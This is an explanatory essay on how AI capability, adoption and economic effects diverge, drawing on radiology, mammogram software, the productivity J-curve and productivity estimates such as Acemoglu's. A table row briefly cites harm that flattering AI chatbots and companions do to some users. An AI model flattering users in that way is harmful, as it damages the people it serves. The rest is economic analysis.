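# AI capability surprises versus surprises in adoption and economic impact

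## What is the difference between a capability, its adoption and its economic effect?

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) can be wrong about what models will be able to do, how quickly people will adopt them, or how much their use will change output, wages or employment. Capability, adoption and economic effect can arrive years apart. A machine can work well long before many firms own one, and many firms can own one before it changes how much they produce. People discussing AI often don't distinguish the three, so a remark such as "AI is ahead of schedule" or "AI has disappointed" could refer to any of them.

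### Hinton's remark about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates the prediction in this remark (software will do the diagnostic task) from the prescription (stop training people), and considers much of the prescription outside Hinton's expertise. The prescription also doesn't follow from the prediction alone, because software can't replace radiologists unless hospitals use it. The remark therefore involves three claims: software will read scans as well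 as radiologists do, hospitals will use it, and hospitals will then need fewer radiologists.

AI could beat radiologists on some narrow tests by 2017. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the example of CheXNet, a model released that year that learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks (standardized tests) for hundreds of diseases. The models do worse in hospitals. Most answer a single question about a single type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested on data from only one hospital.

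Mousa was writing in 2025 about specialized tools, which differ from the newest general-purpose models. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to authorize medical software of this kind, had not authorized any device that runs on generative AI or a large language model. The failures of hospital tools are therefore weak evidence about what the best current models could do with a scan. Hinton now says he was speaking only of image analysis, which in effect keeps his first claim and drops the third. He thinks he was right about the general direction, with AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" (quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*).

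The second claim, about use, is half true. The FDA's list stood at 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 1,094 radiology devices among the 1,430 on the list at the end of 2025. All but 54 of those 1,430 came through a streamlined pathway. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that this pathway requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The maker doesn't have to show that the device performs better than a radiologist, and an authorized device may have no buyers.

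Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, and a more recent opinion piece from a vendor, AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, still gives roughly half. In a 2024 American College of Radiology survey cited in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), 70 percent of radiologists viewed the tools favorably, but only 46 percent said the accuracy met their expectations. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow a department down because someone has to check which of its detections are real.

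The third claim was wrong in direction as well as size. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Mousa gives a lower figure for 2025, $520,000, which is over 48 percent above 2015. *Are radiologists in demand?*, a contributed article on WFTV, cites a 2025 workforce study that counted about 37,500 practicing radiologists and projected 47,000 by 2055. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent across all occupations.

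Some arithmetic shows how the first claim could be entirely true and the third still false. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36 percent of their time reading images. If software took over all of that reading and nothing else changed, the same number of scans would take 64 percent of the old hours, and a 56 percent rise in scans (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56) would bring the hours back to where they started. Imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, when American hospitals replaced film with digital images and reports began to come back faster, although the scanners also improved in those years. The result is sensitive to the 36 percent figure, which comes from hospital staff. For a radiologist who reads scans remotely and spends 80 percent of the day on it, the number of scans would have to grow fivefold. Tests of a model's accuracy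 don't measure the share of time spent reading or the growth in scans. Payment rules also matter, because Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read.

### The stages and their measures

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalize this separation into four stages. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision by a person, team or firm to use the technology, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises. They describe separate limits on the speed of each stage, and so expect the large economic effects to take decades even if the methods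 improve quickly.

Narayanan's slides, titled *AI as Normal Technology* like the essay, pair each stage with the evidence people usually collect about it: benchmarks for methods, "uplift" studies for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the later period in which organizations and laws adapt. The definitions below follow this scheme but are somewhat tighter.

A **capability** is what a model can do on a task, at a stated reliability and cost, when someone prompts and equips it well. *Elicitation* is the use of prompting, tools and further training to bring out an ability. Evaluators usually report capability as a benchmark score or as a *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that a model completes at a given success rate. A high score can mislead readers about which capability was measured. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top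 tenth of people taking the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, at which language models excel, and mostly leaves out the work of a lawyer. Their objection concerns *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

A **product** is a capability in a form that someone can buy or use. People usually mark its arrival by a launch date or, in medicine, an authorization. Uplift studies are more informative because they compare how professionals perform on realistic work with and without the product.

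**Adoption** and **diffusion** concern use. Diffusion has both breadth (how many people or firms use the technology) and depth (how much of their work they use it for). The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study which found that in August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved AI assistance. Measured by number of users, generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20 percent of adults in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores hours of use and the high price of a computer, and that by another measure generative AI might well have spread more slowly.

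An **economic effect** is the change in output, productivity, employment or wages that use of the technology causes. *Labor productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain. In the standard calculation one subtracts the growth of capital and of labor, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output:

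TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labor share × labor growth)

If firms buy many computers, output per hour may rise because each worker has more equipment, while total factor productivity (TFP) changes little.

The definition requires causation, which is hard to establish. The same 2024 study estimated the gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing either end of that range by the matching share of hours gives 0.25, so the range seems to be the share of hours multiplied by an assumed gain of 25 percent per hour. That is a reasonable estimate, but nobody observed it in national output. The 10 percent rise in the number of radiologists doesn't measure AI's effect either, because the population aged and more Americans gained health insurance over the same ten years. The effect of AI is the difference between the actual number of radiologists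 and the number there would have been without AI. The rise refutes the forecast that radiologists would soon be superfluous, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect on their employment.

### What counts as a surprise

A surprise is the gap between a forecast and an outcome on one named variable. It is upward if the outcome exceeded the forecast and downward if it fell short. "AI disappointed" is therefore ambiguous unless the variable is named. It could mean that a model scored lower than someone predicted, that fewer firms bought it than expected, or that the firms that bought it produced no more than before.

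Even a forecast that looks precise can leave unclear which variable it predicts. Hinton gave a date for the first of his three claims but no test for it, and a system's result against radiologists differs between a benchmark and a second hospital. Questions on forecasting sites have the opposite problem, because they need a narrow test to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that is decided by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity in this sense a 95 percent chance by 2040. If it arrives by then, someone who read only the question's title might expect mass unemployment and count its absence against the forecast, which was not about employment.

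The table shows some ways capability, adoption and economic effect can diverge. Most of the expectations in it are informal, because few people write down numerical forecasts for both capability and economic effect.

| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability ahead of forecast, economic effect short of it | Hinton allowed five years. A model beat a panel of radiologists on pneumonia after one, and the number of radiologists rose. |
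| Capability close to forecast, social effects wrong | Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" |
| Capability below expectations, adoption up | GPT-5 in 2025 |
| Adoption high, benefit below expectations | Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, 1998–2010 |
| No leap in capability, social effect above expectations | AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots do to some users |

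The first row holds for one disease on one test. The second, third and fifth rows rest on AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter in which Narayanan and Kapoor develop their essay. They oppose Kokotajlo's view of the future, which gives more weight to their praise for his technical predictions as "eerily accurate", and they report that he conceded the point about social effects. GPT-5 was not the leap in capability that many people had hoped for, but adoption of slower "thinking" models rose dramatically after its launch because the product chose automatically when to use them. Hardly any users had been selecting these models for themselves.

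The mammogram software is the clearest case of wide use with little benefit. In trials, doctors with the software outperformed doctors without it. The FDA approved it in 1998, Medicare began paying for it in 2001, and by 2010 doctors used it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 screening mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. Doctors at those seven performed 20 percent more biopsies than before but found no more cancer.

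### Where capability ends and adoption begins

It is harder to say whether the mammogram software lacked a capability or hospitals used it badly, and most arguments about AI involve the same dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which unreliability keeps a capable method from becoming a useful application. But a model that fails one time in five could equally be said not to have the capability yet. Cost raises the same problem, and so does learning on the job. If a system starts each day without what it learned the day before, it may be missing an ability, or its employer may not have written down the procedures it needs.

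People disagree about how much of the gap between AI's promise and its use in radiology is due to capability and how much to barriers to adoption. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could already replace a great many radiologists, which would make regulation the obstacle. The AuntMinnie article that quotes him argues that AI is not ready. Narayanan's slides are closer to Katz's view on this point, because he doubts that the profession's continued growth is explained by any identified capability at which radiologists outperform AI. Mousa, who cites 20-point drops in model performance between hospitals, attributes more of the problem to the models.

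Here, a problem with reliability, cost or learning on the job counts as a limit on capability if only a change in the model would remove it, and as an obstacle to adoption otherwise. An insurer's refusal to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed is an obstacle to adoption. A high price is also an obstacle to adoption if it comes from the vendor's margin or the work of connecting the software to hospital records, but it is a limit on capability if it comes from the computing power the model needs for each scan. The drop in accuracy at a new hospital is a limit on capability if the model has to learn from local scans to overcome it, and an obstacle to adoption if the hospital can fix it by adjusting its scanners.

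Applied to mammograms, the convention attributes part of the failure to capability and part to use. The software missed some cancers, and only better software could have changed that. But in a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's prompts identified barely half of the malignancies, while a second group found 68 percent in the same films without prompts. Many in the first group seem to have been reassured when no prompt appeared. Training or a different order of work might have corrected this, so it counts as a failure of use. The convention will not settle every case, since it is often unclear in advance what would remove a problem, but it does prevent counting one fact twice, as a missing capability and as slow adoption.

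The distinction between capability and adoption matters most for assessing danger. Productivity statistics measure changes in output across a whole economy, where most people and firms use AI a little and for ordinary work. A capability test measures what one person using AI, or one model acting alone, could do on a particular task, even if nobody has yet done it outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it. If they are right, slow adoption delays both. But if some harms require only one capable model and one user, the danger could grow while productivity stayed flat.

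## Why can a capable system take years to show up in productivity figures?

National productivity has stayed flat for years after the arrival of technologies that plainly worked. In July 1987 the American economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Messer (2026) applies the remark to AI in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*. US productivity growth did pick up about nine years after Solow's remark. According to Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, labor productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2 percent a year from 1996 to 2007, before slowing to 1.0 percent a year from 2008 to 2017.

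### Electric motors in factories

The best-known explanation of Solow's puzzle draws on the history of electric power. Growth in total factor productivity, which economists had learned to treat as a measure of technical progress, had nearly vanished just as microelectronics, fiber optics and biotechnology were arriving. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the Stanford economist Paul David (1990) compared this with electricity's slow start. The lightbulb dates from 1879, but by 1900 only 3 percent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories, according to David's figures, as cited in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

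Factories that switched to electricity early saw almost no measurable gain, according to David's account as retold in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Factories had used one central power source to turn a long shaft, and the machines had to stand side by side along it to draw power. Owners at first put in a large electric motor and kept the shaft. The gain came with the *unit drive*, which gave each machine its own small motor. Without the heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order materials moved through them. Aghion and Bunel date the gains to the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention.

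Part of that thirty-year delay was a wait for better technology rather than slow management, since Aghion and Bunel also credit the gains to smaller motors. The convention in the previous section counts such a wait as a limit on capability. The same must be true of computers, since the machines firms used in the late 1990s were far better than those of 1981. Historical lags therefore overstate how long adoption alone takes.

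The electrical case is good evidence that long delays happen, but it is hard to infer from it how long AI's delay will be. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer paper on the same theme, David stresses that the passage from one technology to the next is contingent and depends on the path taken. The forecast also depends on when the count starts. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that AI's effect on productivity should arrive within a few years. Someone who counted thirty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would expect it in the 2050s.

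### From a working model to a reorganized firm

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), a mathematical model of rapid AI adoption, separates the share of tasks that AI could technically do from the fraction of those tasks that firms actually automate. Multiplying the two gives the share of all tasks that AI takes over, which is 48 percent under Chen's long-run assumptions of 60 percent and 80 percent. Both assumptions are chosen from wide ranges, but the separation is still useful. Chen says the costs of integration, checking, quality assurance and liability hold down the fraction that firms automate.

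To see how adoption takes time, suppose an insurance company wants to use a language model to settle claims, and the model can already judge a typical claim correctly if someone gives it all the documents.

Before an insurer can use a model to process claims, someone has to build and test software that receives a claim, finds the right policy, applies the company's rules and records the decision. The company must also connect that software to its own data. Policies may sit in several databases with incompatible formats, and some of the rules may be unwritten and known only to senior staff. Benchmarks don't measure this work, because their questions usually come with the information needed to answer them.

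Employees also have to check the output. Suppose settling a claim by hand takes 60 minutes, while a model drafts a decision instantly and an employee takes 20 minutes to check it. If one draft in four is wrong and the employee has to start over, the average claim takes 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 35 minutes. If two drafts in three are wrong, it takes 60 minutes and the company saves no time. The company could save more time by checking only a sample of the drafts, but a careful manager would first want a long record of correct decisions, which takes time to build. Chen thinks integration and checking help explain why controlled experiments find speedups of 14 to 56 percent while some studies of realistic work find none.

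Individual workers can learn a new tool quickly. Aghion and Bunel describe a study of an American customer service firm where workers with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive in the first month and about 25 percent more productive after three months. The assistant suggested replies to staff who were already chatting with customers, so the firm didn't have to reorganize anything to use it. If every use of AI were like that, the delay would last only months.

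Redesigning work takes longer. If the insurer's model drafts decisions in seconds but a committee still approves them every Friday, customers wait about as long as before. To benefit, the company has to change who may approve a claim, what the claims staff do and how many of them it employs. Some of the people affected will object. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, cites a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers in which 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The two firms that ran the survey have a commercial interest in AI adoption. Pressure from managers can also lead staff to use AI without benefit. Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say* relays a report that Amazon staff used an in-house AI agent for unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores.

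Regulation and liability can delay automation or put a ceiling on it. The insurer may have to wait for a regulator to approve automated decisions, or for courts to settle who pays when the software wrongly refuses a claim. A rule that a licensed person must sign every refusal, like the Medicare rule on scans, is a ceiling. In Chen's model, it lowers the maximum fraction of tasks that firms will automate until someone changes the rule.

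Even when all of this is done, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the gain. If AI makes half of a job ten times faster and leaves the other half alone, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, and output per hour rises by 82 percent. If a better model makes the same half twenty times faster, the job takes 0.525 of the old time, and output per hour rises by less than another 5 percent. Even an infinitely fast model could only double the original output per hour. A big upward surprise in capability can therefore lead to a very small surprise in output if it speeds up work that was no longer the bottleneck. The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, is a similar effect across whole sectors. As some goods become cheap, the sectors that have not improved make up more of the economy's costs and hold back its growth.

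Productivity gains can also be delayed on tasks that firms do automate. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that when automation is gradual, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 5 percentage points a year in their historical estimates. At that rate, a machine that matches a worker's cost today would be about 28 percent ahead after five years.

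### Unrecorded investment and the J-curve

The steps above also cost money, much of which national accounts fail to count as investment. Statisticians record a server purchase as an investment, but when a company pays its own staff to spend a year redesigning how it processes claims, they usually record only a cost. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) worked out how this affects measured productivity.

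A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It assigns 10 workers to reorganize the firm, and the remaining 90 make 90 units, so measured output per worker falls by 10 percent. If statisticians counted the reorganization as an investment worth 10 units, they would find no fall. Later, when the reorganization is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises from 0.90 to 1.15 units per worker, or 28 percent, although the firm is only 15 percent above where it started. Official productivity growth is too low while firms build up this intangible capital and too high when they draw on it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

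Counting intangible investment can raise measured productivity substantially. In the 2018 working-paper version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues include intangible investment connected with research, software and computer hardware, and find that US total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The ratio of adjusted to official productivity therefore rose by 4.1 percent over those thirteen years, which means official growth was too low by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The effects they found for AI were then small but growing.

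In July 2026, Goldman Sachs published an estimate of how long the dip lasted for the personal computer. Lichtenberg reports that its economist Elsie Peng used data that followed many industries over many years. PCs were a modest drag on productivity for the first four years. Statistically significant gains appeared only after eight years, and the effect peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the PC's commercial debut in 1981, the gains from AI would begin around 2030 and peak around 2034.

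Peng names three causes of the delay. Semiconductors and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s. Many applications, above all the internet, were worth little until enough people used them. The largest cause was that firms had to reorganize. Goldman estimates that each dollar of computing hardware needed at least $1.70 of intangible investment to go with it, and firms did not increase their spending on reorganization until the mid-1990s. The industries that spent the most on redesigning work gained the most, and they weren't necessarily the earliest buyers.

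The panel fits the J-curve well but doesn't prove it. Early PCs may have been worth less to many firms than they cost, which would also produce a drag. And the gains could have begun before year eight but been too small at first to distinguish statistically from chance.

For AI, Goldman finds that hardware investment is rising faster than it did at the same stage of the computer boom, while investment in reorganizing work seems to be rising more slowly. Some of that difference may again be a measurement problem. An Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of AI-related intangible spending in 2026. Semafor puts likely capital spending for the year at $700 billion, which would correspond to nearly $1.2 trillion of intangible spending at the old ratio of $1.70 per dollar of capital spending. The comparison is loose because technology companies build most of the data centers and rent them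 to the firms that have to reorganize, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

### An illustration with an adoption curve

Technologies often spread along an S-shaped *logistic* curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from data. Let the share of the economy that has fully adopted AI after *t* years be

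adoption = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × (t − 8)))

so that half the economy has adopted it in year 8. Suppose also that full adoption would raise output by 20 percent in one world and by 10 percent in another, where the models are half as useful. The table gives the contribution to annual growth, in percentage points of the original output.

| Years | Adoption | Added growth if full effect is 20% | Added growth if full effect is 10% |
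|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 2% to 8% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 to 8 | 8% to 50% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 8 to 12 | 50% to 88% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 12 to 16 | 88% to 98% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In the first three years, a twofold difference in how useful the models are changes growth by 0.2 points a year, which is small compared with the ordinary variation in productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel's US averages for 1984–1995, 1996–2007 and 2008–2017 differ from one another by 0.4 to 1.2 points, even though averaging over a decade or more smooths out the swings of single years. The 0.2 points is also smaller than the measurement error in the J-curve estimates, which imply that official figures understated growth by 0.3 points a year between 2004 and 2017. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) write in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that AI's aggregate signal in the actual data is still hard to separate from typical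 fluctuations.

Random variation in annual growth makes a small difference hard to detect. Assume, again only for illustration, that growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of three years then has a standard error of 1/√3, or nearly 0.6 points, about three times the 0.2-point difference in the example. If the difference stayed at 0.2 points, it would take 100 years of data before it equaled two standard errors. But between years 3 and 8 it averages about 0.85 points, against a standard error of 0.45 for a five-year average, so an economist could begin to tell the two worlds apart around year 8.

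Even if measured perfectly, early productivity figures alone can't distinguish a very useful technology that few firms have adopted from a moderately useful one that more firms have adopted. If the middle of the adoption curve in the world with the 10 percent effect came a year and a half earlier, at year 6.5, growth in the first three years would be just under 0.4 points a year. That is almost the same as in the world with the 20 percent effect and slower adoption. Telling the two apart requires measuring adoption directly.

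### Acemoglu's estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu has given the most influential argument that the effect will be small even after ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

The reasoning is simple. If tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy become 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with 0.5 percent fewer resources. Acemoglu builds the share of affected tasks from two numbers. Language models could speed up tasks worth 19.9 percent of GDP, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those. The product is 4.6 percent of GDP. With an average cost saving of about 14.4 percent, the gain is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144, or about 0.66 percent over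 ten years. That is less than 0.07 points a year. (Some sources quote 0.7 percent, which is the result in his 2024 version.)

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, and puts his lower estimate at less than 0.53 percent, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Many of the remaining tasks are harder because the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success for a model to learn from.

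The inputs measure different things, so it matters which of them later events have changed. The 19.9 percent is a capability input, from a 2023 study of what the language models of that time could help with. The cost saving is also mainly a capability input. It rests on two 2023 studies of early language-model tools, which found that workers became about 27 percent more productive on average. Acemoglu scales this down because wages are only part of costs. The 23 percent is the adoption input. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and is the share of vision tasks for which US firms would have found AI worth its price at the time. Part of that price is the cost of computing, so the figure isn't purely about adoption, but it concerns whether firms would buy the software rather than what the software can do.

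Doubling either the capability input, from 19.9 to 39.8 percent, or the adoption input, from 23 to 46 percent, raises the ten-year gain to 1.32 percent. The formula multiplies its inputs, so a reader can't tell from the total which one changed. A low value for one input also limits the gain from raising another. If AI could help with every task in the economy and nothing else changed, the gain would be 0.23 × 0.144, or 3.3 percent over ten years, only about a third of a percentage point a year. If capability has advanced beyond the models of 2023, Acemoglu's figure should therefore be higher, but it may not be dramatically higher unless adoption and savings per task rise as well.

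### Higher estimates from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel change three inputs to Acemoglu's formula, keep his labor share of 0.57, and get productivity gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Their central estimate, 0.68 points, is about ten times his.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
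| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |

For exposure, Aghion and Bunel prefer a study that looks at the abilities a job requires to one that looks at its individual tasks. This choice accounts for the largest part of the gap. Both studies date from 2023, so the difference has little to do with newer or better models and comes from how each study defines exposure. Aghion and Bunel also have to assume that 60 percent of tasks means about 60 percent of GDP, which the study they prefer doesn't establish.

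They have a stronger reason for the higher adoption figure than for the higher cost saving. Acemoglu's adoption figure of 23 percent assumes that AI will cost as much in ten years as it did at the time of the study. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year. In the computer vision study's projections, roughly half of the tasks would become worth automating within ten years at about that pace, and about 80 percent would if costs fell by 50 percent a year. For the cost saving, they include an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because the programming task was so narrow.

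Aghion and Bunel base a second estimate on history. The electricity boom of the 1920s raised Europe's annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points, and the computer boom raised America's by 0.8. If AI is comparable, it should raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 points for a decade. The weakness of this estimate is that people disagree about whether AI is comparable to electricity. In both estimates, the extra growth ends once the whole economy has adopted the technology.

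Other estimates fall in between or well outside. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* combines gains on individual tasks with likely adoption rates in a multi-sector model and estimates a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points of total factor productivity a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework with more recent inputs and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Karger and colleagues report its result as a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, which is more than double Acemoglu's but still small. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic applied the same framework to data on how people use its Claude models and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Haskel and Corrado cite a range of 0.12 to 3.5 points a year for labor productivity.

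These figures are estimates, each made by multiplying a few uncertain numbers, so a moderate change in each number can alter the result tenfold. They also give a total for the decade but not its timing, and if adoption follows an S-shaped curve, most of that total would come late.

The formula also leaves things out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important channels. One such channel is that AI might help people produce new ideas, which could raise growth permanently. Aghion and Bunel call their own estimate a possible lower bound for this reason. They think practical limits will slow this too, because an AI system can propose millions of new materials, but somebody still has to make and test them in a laboratory. They also say their estimate could be too high because a few large companies control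 the data and computing power that AI needs and might keep competitors out.

### Where the historical comparison is weak

Skeptics of David's comparison said years ago that computers and electricity spread in different ways, and *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the comparison with further evidence. AI differs from electricity even more than computers did. A factory owner had to install new wiring and often put up a new building, while a company that already has computers and an internet connection can subscribe to an AI service in an afternoon and use a data center someone else has paid for. Two of Peng's three causes of the PC's slow start therefore seem weaker now. Firms can rent expensive hardware by the hour, and an AI model that drafts contracts is useful to its first customer, unlike email, which needs other users.

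AI may also help with its own installation. A language model can write the code that connects two databases, convert old records or draft new procedures, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Messer, who founded an AI company, says that the businesses in its network fix their problems in weeks instead of years, and he expects AI to show up in the productivity figures after five to eight years, rather than the fifteen that computers took. He has an obvious interest in that forecast, and his customers are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most firms.

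The third cause of delay, reorganization, was the largest, and cheap software reduces it the least. Rapid model progress could even prolong it, because a firm that expects next year's model to do twice as much has a reason to wait before redesigning its departments around this year's.

How much time AI could save on its own adoption depends on which steps it speeds up. Suppose a firm would need two years to connect its systems and six more to retrain people, change their jobs and satisfy its regulators. If AI did the connecting ten times faster, the total would fall from eight years to 6.2. AI would have to shorten the negotiations among managers, staff and regulators to bring the total down to three or four years, and there is much less evidence that it can.

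## How widely is AI used, and what has it done to productivity so far?

At the start of October 2026, 24.6 percent of American firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 and almost 22 percent in late July 2026. The figures come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which draws on 1.2 million businesses and sends questions to about 200,000 of them every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the whole series.

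### A survey with a changing question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. The Bureau then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the share rose almost at once to 17 percent. The old wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Most of the jump that appears when the two series are joined therefore comes from the change in wording.

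The U.S. Census Bureau changed its survey wording again in October 2026, when an executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms reporting use was 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new term and 25.0 percent in the second, so the term doesn't seem to have confused many firms.

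It is hard to say whether adoption has sped up. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, notes that the old series gained 4.0 percentage points in the year to October 2025. The new series gained 7.3 points in the next eleven months. That is a faster rise in percentage points but a slower one in proportion, because the old series grew by two-thirds, from about 6 to 10 percent, while the new one grew by 42 percent. The two series also use different survey questions, which makes them hard to compare.

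AI adoption among large firms rose in 2026, after a few months of flat data in 2025 had led some people to think it had stopped. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing AI use among firms with 250 or more employees falling from about 14 percent to 12 percent. Two months later, *The Economist* joked that GPT might stand for "Generally Paused Technology" (Conversable Economist, 2025). On a broader survey question, the share of these firms using AI rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in October, according to Willison's averages of six surveys.

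Firms' six-month forecast of their own AI adoption was close to the actual result. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that the expected share six months later was 22 percent. The actual share in late July was 21.8 percent.

### Why other surveys report nearly 90 percent

McKinsey's 2026 survey found that nearly nine in ten respondents' organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026). An opinion piece in The National cites a figure of 88 percent from Stanford's AI Index for the year before. These results are compatible with the Census figure because they come from a different question put to different firms.

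Company size explains part of the difference. If a company has 20 departments and each independently has a 10 percent chance of using AI, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. A survey that asks about any use in the company would therefore count about 88 percent of such companies as adopters, although only a tenth of their departments use AI. The same survey would count about 10 percent of companies with a single department.

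Some surveys also weight their answers by employment. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), this approximates the share of the labor force working at firms that have adopted AI. If one factory with 910 employees uses AI and nine shops with 10 employees each don't, 10 percent of the firms use AI but 91 percent of the workers are at a firm that does. Weighting raises the Census figure for the turn of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 percent. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which is also weighted by employment, found 78 percent in November 2025, so the rest of the gap must come from the wording, the mix of firms or the person who answers.

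The choice of sample affects adoption estimates most for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of people who had completed a Goldman Sachs training program for business owners. In the Census data, 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI. Owners who sign up for a training program are probably keener on new tools than most.

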